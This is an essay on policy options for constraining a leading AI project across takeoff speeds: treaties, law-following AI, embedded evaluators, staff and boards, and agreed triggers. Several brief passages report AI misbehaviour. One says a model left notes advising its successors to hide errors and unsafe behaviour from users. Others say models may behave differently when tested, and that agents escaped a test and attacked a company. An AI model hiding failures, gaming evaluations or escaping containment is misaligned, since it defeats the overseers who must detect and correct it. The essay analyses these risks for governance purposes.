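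A more damaging attack would be more likely to start a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that projects may become well protected against spies and hackers. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, a situation they regard as dangerously unstable.

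Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without their scheme. States that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage anyway, so it would be safer to discuss the red lines and the order of responses in advance. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down its power grid. A state that raced despite the threats would still have to spend money on protection that could otherwise go to research.

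Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have automated research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. That fits the one-year takeoff, but in the two-week takeoff a rival would have only 14 days to detect the research, decide to attack a nuclear power and do enough damage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that better monitoring would let states choose earlier red lines. MIRI would set the red lines earlier still, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Spies can detect either of these years in advance, but it is harder to persuade anyone that a new chip factory justifies an attack.

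Hendrycks and Khoja are right that fear of sabotage could lead states to negotiate, but it is less clear that this fear could replace an agreement. MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because threats are supposed to secure access for inspectors, but a state can't target its threats well until inspectors have told it what its rival is doing.

Governments may also do nothing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over seemingly harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself at great speed. An attack at that point would also have the least time to work. Taiwan, which supplies most advanced chips, adds to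 the danger because the two countries could already go to war over it.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government had accepted a limit on how capable its AI could become. The clearest understanding between Washington and Beijing came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement reduces one risk of war but does not restrict the leading AI project.

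A hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government. A quick call with technical details could have reduced that suspicion, but only if Beijing believed it. A hotline could also help a government detect a problem and decide what to do sooner, but it would not let either side make the other stop.

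According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on 30 November for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for this than a meeting of allies. The independent checks could develop into an inspection system if governments allowed inspectors to see unreleased models.

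There is little time to negotiate an agreement if the AI Futures Project is right that AI could take over AI research in 2027. Political support is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could improve safety at home and avoid provoking a race while talks continue. If they are right about China, negotiators would have more time than talk of a race suggests.

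### Treaty time and takeoff time

Past negotiations give an idea of how long an AI agreement would take. The table assumes each process starts on the first day of takeoff.

| Process | Time taken | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final talks on the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests | 10 days | 71% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Longest wait for access to a disputed site under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 24 days | over | 7% | 0.3% |
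| Washington–Moscow hotline, from agreement to operation, 1963 | 71 days | over | 19% | 1% |
| Baruch Plan, from proposal to the commission's vote | 199 days | over | 55% | 3% |
| Iran nuclear deal, from interim to final agreement | about 20 months | over | over for almost 8 months | 8% |
| First US–Soviet agreements on limiting missiles, 1969–1972 | 30 months | over | over for 18 months | 13% |

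The test-ban talks were quick partly because diplomats had been working on the subject since 1958. The negotiators also left underground tests legal, so they didn't have to settle the hardest question, which was how to inspect for them. Negotiators of an AI treaty could save time in the same way by covering only the largest data centres, but this would let smaller projects continue.

In the two-week takeoff, the states would need a treaty in force before takeoff began, with rules on chips and preparations that inspectors could check months earlier. The treaty would still fail if it allowed states to argue for 24 days over access to a building. In the one-year takeoff, governments could sign a draft that was ready, but they would probably not have time to write one, agree on it and train the inspectors. A text like MIRI's is therefore worth preparing even while no government wants it.

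The twenty-year takeoff leaves time to negotiate a treaty, but also time for a signatory to change its mind. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defence after 30 years, giving the six months' notice that the treaty required. If a state gave six months' notice on the first day of a one-year takeoff, it would be free of its obligations halfway through. An AI treaty would therefore need a much longer notice period, with inspectors staying until that period ended.

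## Testing constraints inside the project

Courts, regulators and foreign governments have to find out what a project is doing before they can respond. The people and AI systems that do the work can refuse an order as soon as they receive it. This helps only if they are willing to refuse and the project can't easily replace them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, who helped design the Windfall Clause, has proposed "law-following AI", which would be trained to obey the law even when its owners tell it not to. Such a system would refuse to hide assets, bribe a judge or help with a coup. The proposal addresses a weakness in any agreement about what happens after AGI. A company keeps its promises only if those who act for it carry them out, and after AGI its AI might do most of that work.

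In O'Keefe's example, companies X and Y are both close to AGI. They consider sharing the profits, on condition that both take minimum safety measures, so that neither has to rush. But X worries that if Y wins and tells its AI to maximise shareholders' returns, the AI could create a second AI that earns money in secret and sends it straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim it even after finding out. If Y's AI earned \$1 trillion and diverted \$900 billion (illustrative figures), an equal split of the rest would give X \$50 billion instead of \$500 billion. The AI might also corrupt the court that heard X's complaint. Because X can foresee this, it probably won't sign the profit-sharing agreement.

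O'Keefe suggests adding terms about the AI itself:

- Both companies make all their sufficiently advanced AI systems law-following.
- A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, can check the systems and how the companies develop them.
- Each company instructs its AI to treat the agreement as binding on the AI too.
- In a dispute, neither side uses AI to its advantage unless the other has equal access to it.
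- If a term is ambiguous, the reading that restricts the AI and its owner more applies.

The instruction to treat the agreement as binding matters because breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and employees are not usually parties to their employer's contracts. An AI that only avoided crimes might help Y break the agreement and pay any damages a court awarded.

Under these terms, Y's AI would refuse to create the secret earner. Y could still legally avoid paying, for example by reinvesting all its revenue so that it had no profit to share. O'Keefe accepts that the agreement would have loopholes, but X would have much better reason to sign.

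Law-following AI would also make coups harder, because a would-be dictator whose AI refused illegal orders would again need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

### Choosing which law to follow

Researchers now treat this idea as part of a wider field. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which O'Keefe co-wrote, proposes using law in three ways: as rules for AI to obey, as a source of methods for interpreting unclear rules, and as a model for relationships of trust. For instance, Y's AI passed duties to a sub-agent, its secret earner, and the law of agency specifies when an agent may do that. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has more public legitimacy than the principles companies write for their own models, because legislatures and courts make it through accountable processes.

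Someone still has to decide which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including where the AI operates, where its servers are and where its developer is based. A leading company could move its servers to a country with convenient laws, so a rule based on server location would constrain it very little.

Interpretation matters as much. Suppose the contract gives X half of "Y's profits". A literal reading would allow the secret earner, because money that never reaches Y is not Y's profit, but a reading based on the contract's purpose would forbid it. O'Keefe's rule about ambiguity would settle this case in X's favour, but an AI that is much better at law than its inspectors might find a reading that nobody thought to exclude.

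Much harmful conduct is legal. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" on good behaviour and say it should be combined with other safeguards. An AI trained only to follow the law would have accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use, which Anthropic refused.

### Ways around law-following

The winner holds its AI's weights, so it could retrain the model to remove its constraints. Researchers have often removed refusals from existing models with a small amount of extra training. A law-following AI might decline to help, but a few engineers could do the work themselves. An inspector could use a cryptographic fingerprint to check that the running model matches the approved version, but would need access to the data centres, and someone would have to act on a mismatch.

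A project could also change the law instead of the AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents becoming users and makers of law as well as subjects of it. They already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. If a government relied on the leading project's AI to draft its statutes, the project could get the laws it wanted without breaking any. Kolt hopes that people and AI will reshape the law together while preserving human control. X and Y could protect their deal by tying the AI's duties to the law as it stood when they signed, although they would then miss later improvements.

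Training might not work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a model that refuses an inspector's request to commit fraud might still comply outside the test.

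Even a small failure rate adds up if each generation of AI trains the next. If law-following has a 99% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 90% chance of surviving all ten generations. At 95% per handover, that falls to 60%. In the twenty-year takeoff, inspectors would have two years to find and repair a failure before the next generation arrived, compared with 1.4 days in the two-week takeoff.

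### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators were already doing a form of inspection in autumn 2026. Under Amodei's pacing plan, they check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic let in six people from METR in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they received company computers, office space and internal tools, and staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

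OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks: Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce reviews its alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training. The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

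| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people |
| Duration | ongoing | four months |
| Conversations with staff | as with a colleague, apart from restricted subjects | with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; some sensitive material within them |
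| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators can tell the public how redactions affected their work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

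OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so that employee can't raise concerns in confidence. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

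Two other limits matter more for a project that might win. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a leading project has the most reason to keep its best model internal.

### Independence and power

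According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic does pay Accenture for evaluations, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its evaluation team might not.

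*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. The objection is fair, but METR has published findings that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

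Publication can also be slow. METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. The related study of Anthropic's pace of research took 78 days before METR wrote up the results. Both studies were separate from the embedded programme, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in them. Residents with permanent access should notice problems sooner, but careful assessments still take time, as the next table shows. The table again assumes one new generation of models for each of ten doublings.

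| Assessment | Length | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | over for 4 weeks | 1.2 generations | 0.06 generations |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace | 78 days | over for 9 weeks | 2.1 generations | 0.1 generations |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | over for 15 weeks | 3.3 generations | 0.2 generations |

In the one-year takeoff, every one of these assessments would describe a model that the project had already replaced.

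The methods are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of an AI, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can dispute it. Anthropic's redactions make that harder, though its worry about speeding up competitors is legitimate.

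The most serious gap is that an evaluator who finds something alarming can report it but can't stop the work. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But those regulators can restrict a bank's business or close it. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Directors and staff

A company's directors have the authority to stop work, but they need people who will carry out their decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it gave only the vague explanation that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to any staff who left. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had supported the dismissal.

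The staff were the stronger check, and they defended the chief executive. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about \$86 billion. A board that wants to halt a dangerous project would need to explain the danger quickly to employees, who would weigh its evidence against their own financial interests.

Employees have sometimes restrained their company. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen later resigned. Google announced on 1 June that it would not renew the contract. But Maven was a small part of Google's business, and a leading AI project would be much more reluctant to give up its central work.

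Resignations by individuals have had less effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the state of the world. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over an agreement the company had already signed with the Pentagon. Such departures draw attention to a problem, but they also remove a sceptic who could have raised later problems.

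Employees who stay can report wrongdoing, at some risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside evaluators, apparently over how they had shared information. Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to make others more cautious about talking to evaluators, but does not judge whether OpenAI was justified.

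California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In a two-week takeoff, the first update would arrive after the takeoff was over. The protection applies to a company's own employees, so it probably doesn't cover an evaluator employed by METR.

### When AI does most of the work

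Threatening to leave gives staff leverage only while the project needs them. The earlier formula for research speed, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, gives a rough idea of how this leverage declines. If AI supplies a share $a$ of the research labour and every human researcher leaves, research on the same chips continues at $a^{0.55}$ times its former speed.

| Share of research labour from AI | Speed after a complete walkout | A one-year takeoff would then last |
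|---|---|---|
| 26% | 48% | 25 months |
| 50% | 68% | 18 months |
| 90% | 94% | just under 13 months |
| 99% | 99% | 12 months and 2 days |

The 26% is Anthropic's estimate for Claude in August 2026. At that level, a walkout would probably hurt the project much more than the table implies, because the formula treats people and AI as interchangeable. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat. While that remains true, a few dozen specialists could hold up the whole project. Their leverage could weaken suddenly once AI learned to make those contributions itself.

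Staff would also become less able to expose wrongdoing. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, fewer people will know enough to report anything. A manager who wanted to hide a plan could give it to the AI and tell no one. At that point, whether the AI refuses would matter more than whether the staff do.

People might keep some power after they stop doing the research by controlling access. If a training run could start only when two employees turned physical keys, they could block it no matter how little of the research they did. The company would have to set this up while it still needed their goodwill, and let them refuse without immediately being replaced.

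### What could work within two weeks

Each of these checks can act within a two-week takeoff, but only if someone has prepared it beforehand.

| Check | Fastest response | What must be in place before takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | seconds | tested training that carries over to each new generation, and protection against retraining |
| Embedded evaluators | hours, for a warning | a confidential line to someone with the power to stop work |
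| Staff | hours or days | agreed grounds for refusing, legal protection, and control of access |
| Board | a day | evidence ready to show staff and investors, and people who will carry out an order to stop |

Evaluators are much more useful when an official can act on their warnings. If they raised the alarm on day one and a regulator with existing powers took three days to respond, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, work could stop on day four. In late 2026, no American regulator had the power to stop training runs, and the evaluators' agreements with the companies did not create that power.

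A board could stop work even sooner, but it would have to withstand the reaction. OpenAI's directors held out for five days. In the two-week takeoff, where capability doubles ten times at even intervals, it would rise about twelvefold in five days if engineers kept the system running during the dispute.

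## Choosing constraints when the takeoff speed is unknown

Governments and companies have to prepare constraints before they know whether takeoff will last two weeks, one year or twenty years. Preparing for the wrong speed can waste the effort. A treaty that takes months to enforce is useless in a two-week takeoff, and a company's promise could lapse long before a twenty-year takeoff ends.

### What different speeds imply for early work

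In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, but anyone who can influence the speed should try to make takeoff slow. (Their "fast" includes takeoffs lasting months.)

One argument is that an extra safety researcher working in advance matters more if takeoff is fast, even if a slow takeoff would be safer. In a slow takeoff, researchers would see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also grow, and people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A fast takeoff would leave little time for either, so work done in advance would make up much of the total.

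They thought it would be a mistake to base overall strategy on a fast takeoff, because strategy can affect the speed. Their example is AI that imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand, which would make it especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But it might also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A government that assumes takeoff will last two weeks may likewise dismiss treaties as too slow and decide to race, which could shorten the takeoff.

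Forethought lists reasons why some problems can't wait until advanced AI can help: they arise early, the chance to deal with them closes early, the solution takes a long time to put in place, or people will agree on a solution only while they don't know who will benefit. Nearly all of these reasons make it urgent to bind a future winner.

### Three strategies and theories of victory

Most proposals for governing advanced AI follow one of three strategies. Each suits a different combination of takeoff speed and other conditions, including how hard it is to make AI do what people intend (the alignment problem).

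| Strategy | Plan | Takeoff speed | Other conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Several developers work under common rules and use AI to build defences | Works best if slow, because rules and defences take time to spread | Alignment is fairly easy; rivals will cooperate |
| Strategic advantage | One country or alliance takes charge of its AI companies and tries to stay ahead | More attractive if fast, because a single authority can decide quickly | Rivals won't cooperate; attack is easier than defence |
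| Global moratorium | States halt the most advanced development everywhere | Most needed if fast, but states must agree on it beforehand | Alignment is very hard; inspectors can verify the halt |

The strategies also differ in how easily a government can switch to another one. A government that starts with cooperative development can later tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium, or take over a company. An arms race is much harder to call off, because rivals who have started their own projects have little reason to trust an offer to stop. A failed moratorium can also be worse than none if it slows only the most careful developers. These differences are a good argument for starting with cooperation and preparing a moratorium as a fallback when nobody knows the takeoff speed. The argument assumes there will be time to switch, but in a two-week takeoff there would be time only if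 the switch were automatic.

Convergence Analysis recommends choosing the destination first. A "theory of victory", a term borrowed from warfare, combines an endgame in which the risk of an AI catastrophe stays negligible with a plausible plan for reaching it. The endgame should be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years. This standard is demanding because even a 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

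Convergence Analysis considers three candidates: a moratorium; defensive acceleration, in which governments and companies develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones; and an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce security on everyone. The leviathan would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. In 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on atomic bombs to force most other countries to disarm. A leviathan might be quick enough for a fast takeoff, but nobody could correct a mistake in its design afterwards.

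Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to be a set of conditional plans, such as one for a fast takeoff and another for a slow one. Until it is clear which plan applies, it favours measures that help with several, such as more capable governance organisations. For example, a regulator with the power to stop a training run could enforce either a moratorium or the rules of cooperative development.

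### One breach and six constraints

Suppose developers need a licence that forbids them to use a new model for AI research until a regulator approves it. No American regulator had this power in late 2026. Suppose also that a company four months ahead of its closest rival breaks this condition on the fifth day of takeoff, and evaluators working inside the company report it the next day. As before, each enforcer keeps its power until the last day of takeoff, and capability doubles ten times at even intervals. The response times come from the cases and assumptions in earlier sections.

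| Constraint | Time needed after the report | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract: a full lawsuit, as in *Musk v. OpenAI* | 27 months | too late | too late | in time, 11% of the way through |
| Regulator's stop order, under an existing power | 3 days | in time, on day 9 | in time, 2% of the way through | in time |
| Chip cut-off: a data-centre owner gives notice | 90 days | too late | in time, 26% | in time, 1% |
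| Developers' accord: the second project stops holding back | none | no effect, because the rival is months from takeoff | weak, because the leader gets about 10 times ahead | strong, because the two are nearly level |
| Treaty: 24 days to get into a site, 45 to decide, 15 to act | 84 days | too late | in time, 25% | in time, 1% |
| Law-following AI: refuses to take part in the breach | seconds | in time, if its training has held | in time, if its training has held | in time, if its training has held |

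In the two-week takeoff, an order that stopped only new training would not be enough, even if it arrived in time. By day nine, the company's AI would be about 86 times as capable as at the start, and the company could still use it. The order would therefore have to cover use as well as training. In the one-year takeoff, capability would have risen by only about 19% by day nine.

The three-day response is possible only if legislators have already created the power. Better preparation could also make some of the slower constraints fast enough to work. For example, the contract could work in the one-year takeoff if there were a standing board and someone could enforce its ruling promptly. A government could also order the data-centre owner to switch off the chips at once instead of giving notice.

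Law-following AI is the fastest constraint, but in the two-week takeoff the project would be using its third new generation of models by the fifth day, and the law-following training might not have survived every handover from one generation to the next. In the one-year takeoff, the company would still be using the model that inspectors had tested.

### A different lead or slower detection

The length of the lead matters most for the accord because it is the only constraint here that relies on a rival catching up. The next table shows how far ahead the leader gets.

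| Lead | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | about 1,000 times | 1.8 times | 1.03 times |
| Four months | about 1,000 times | about 10 times | 1.12 times |
| One year | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times | 1.4 times |

With a one-month lead, the accord could constrain the leader even in the one-year takeoff, because a rival that stopped holding back would be a serious competitor. With a one-year lead, the leader would finish its takeoff just as its rival began. The other constraints would take effect on the same days as before.

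A short lead also gives the regulator a stronger reason to make every developer stop at the same capability level, because a rival one month behind would overtake the leader if only the leader had to stop for 90 days.

Now suppose the lead is still four months, but the evaluators take three months to notice the breach. In the two-week takeoff, every constraint fails except law-following AI. In the one-year takeoff, the stop order arrives on day 98, when the company's AI is more than six times as capable as at the start. The treaty takes effect on day 179 and the chip cut-off on day 185, about halfway through. If the second project held back for those three months, as the accord required, the leader would get about 57 times ahead instead of 10 times. The delay makes little difference in the twenty-year takeoff.

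Five of the six constraints start with the same report, so slow detection delays all five. Adding another treaty or contract would do little to prevent this. A second source of information, such as staff who can report in confidence, would help more.

Only the stop order and law-following AI work at all three takeoff speeds, so governments and companies can prepare both without knowing the speed. This fits the advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) to invest first in things useful in every scenario, including technical expertise and the capacity to monitor AI. The report also warns that if human-level AI arrives as early as some company leaders forecast, many preparations may not be ready.

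### The likeliest speed or the most important one?

A planner can prepare for the takeoff speed that seems most likely or for the one at which preparation would do the most good. To compare these options, the planner can multiply the probability of each speed by the benefit of having prepared for it if it occurs. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 5% chance and a slow one has a 30% chance. Preparing for the fast takeoff is then the better choice if it would do more than six times as much good in a fast takeoff as preparing for the slow one would do in a slow takeoff.

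Neglect can easily give the fast takeoff a sixfold advantage. If a slow takeoff attracts 100 times as much work, and the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, an extra month of work does 100 times as much good in the fast takeoff. But this assumes that the work is equally likely to succeed in both takeoffs. If constraints are 50 times less likely to hold in a two-week takeoff, the advantage falls to a factor of two, below six, and the slow takeoff is the better target.

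Luuk argues that experiments take time, however intelligent the researcher, which is a reason to think very fast takeoffs are unlikely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay at their historical level and nothing else slows it. That would be a medium takeoff, during which most of the constraints in the worked case can take effect.

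Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the related choice of whether to prepare for full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts a faster takeoff if automation comes early. It roughly estimates that, if AI didn't take over, the future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely on the earlier date. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

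The note concludes that the best choice depends on what people can contribute. Researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on the earlier dates, while funders can do more if they have time to build new organisations. Work on preventing AI-enabled coups probably has the most effect if automation is more than ten years away, partly because humanity is then more likely to avoid an AI takeover. This is a problem for anyone who wants to constrain a winner, because a winner is most likely to emerge if automation comes early.

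Constraints that work at several speeds are easier to choose. A law that lets a regulator stop training within days is useful in all three takeoffs and imposes little burden until it is used. It makes sense to pass that law first, even if a two-week takeoff is very unlikely, and spend most of the remaining effort on medium takeoffs, where treaties and control over chips can still help. This argument doesn't justify burdensome measures that would be useful only in a two-week takeoff.

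### Triggers agreed in advance

Burdensome constraints can wait if everyone agrees beforehand on what will trigger them. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Without an agreed trigger, even widespread alarm can lead to little action. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first pacing essay. A delay of that length would take up about a fifth of a one-year takeoff.

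Forethought has worked out one such trigger in some detail. A panel of experts would use AI benchmarks, investment and economic data to decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could take part if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on topics such as further AI development, new weapons and how to protect democracy once armies no longer need people.

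The threshold has to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but early enough that other countries can still resist the leader. By its own account, the proposal mainly helps in a medium takeoff. In a fast one, the intelligence explosion could be well under way before the delegates met, so the pause would have to start automatically. The proposal also needs a leader that is more than a month ahead, because a leader with a one-month lead would lose that lead entirely by pausing alone.

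One commenter worried that the panel might declare an explosion too early, or that everyone might wait for one that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress. The commenter also pointed out that countries might promise more if they thought they would never have to deliver. That could help negotiators get signatures, but a government that never expected the trigger to apply would have a strong reason to dispute it later.

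A trigger also depends on information that companies often keep private. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms improve. They also propose that companies and data-centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs, which is less disruptive than closing a whole data centre.

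Triggers can work in stages. The limits that OpenAI proposed in November could move as safeguards improve and people become more capable, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages. Governments could tie each stage to a measured capability, so that inspectors would already be working when the strictest rules took effect.

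### Slowing the takeoff itself

Governments could give all enforcers more time instead of making each one faster. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal between the United States and China. If the deal stretched a one-year takeoff to ten years, the 27-month lawsuit in the worked case would finish less than a quarter of the way through the takeoff.

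A slower takeoff can also shrink the leader's advantage, depending on when the limit starts. If the limit applies only once a project enters takeoff, the second project begins takeoff four months after the leader, which ends up only 1.26 times ahead. If the limit slows all AI research tenfold from the start, the four-month lag becomes 40 months, and the leader is still 10 times ahead. The scenario would also reduce the gap by having the two countries share their research.

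*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a case against slowing down too early, based on what OpenAI's leaders had written. Researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, so time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. A pause before takeoff might also let unused chips pile up, and developers could use them all when the pause ended, which would make takeoff faster.

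One reader of the post guessed that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later. Another guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both are right, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of 30. If only the first is right, the pause is still worthwhile as long as time during takeoff is less than twice as valuable as time now. The case against pausing is also weaker if governments limit the supply of chips as well as their use, because fewer chips then pile up.

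Another reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. That is true of companies acting alone, but a waiting period enforced on every developer could lengthen a takeoff that would otherwise be fast. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to want this even if progress would level off by itself. As *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports, even a temporary acceleration would leave people less prepared at each level of capability.

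Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections to the ten-year delay, including doubts that either country would agree to it. The delay's designers also worry about what would happen if the deal broke down, which is partly why they don't recommend a complete shutdown. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the designers, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so American rules would slow both. The United States would not have to wait for a treaty, but it would have to trust that China would not overtake it after it slowed down.

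### Could the controls create a winner?

A regulator that can stop every AI developer within three days can also use that power to stop all but one. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back everyone except a favoured company. In the one-year takeoff, if the government stopped only the leader's rivals for two months, a four-month lead would grow to six months, and the leader would be 32 times ahead instead of 10 times.

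Concentration can also happen without favouritism, for instance if only large companies can afford to comply. Restrictions on release can have a similar effect if a company's staff keep using models that nobody else can. For this reason, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the ten-year plan, supports the plan's recommendation to limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of its public ones.

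Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* distinguishes the direct effect of a rule from the powers a government acquires to enforce it. A ban on cocaine directly affects people who want cocaine, but enforcing it has also led to unannounced police raids and street searches. Rules for large data centres need less intrusive enforcement, because inspectors only need to check a limited number of buildings. MIRI's draft treaty would require much wider searches, because it sets a limit of 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites.

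The objection to a powerful regulator is weaker if takeoff is fast. In a two-week takeoff with no controls, power would probably end up concentrated in the leading company anyway, so the regulator may be the smaller danger. In a twenty-year takeoff, the leader is barely ahead of its rivals, and officials could keep emergency powers for decades after the reason for them had gone. Since nobody knows which to expect, legislators should make it easy to stop a project briefly but hard to keep it stopped or to exempt a rival. For example, a regulator could act alone for the first 30 days but need a court's approval to continue. Every order would cover all developers above the same capability level, including any that the government owned. The regulator's power to issue orders would expire every few years unless the legislature renewed it, but it would not expire while an order was in force.
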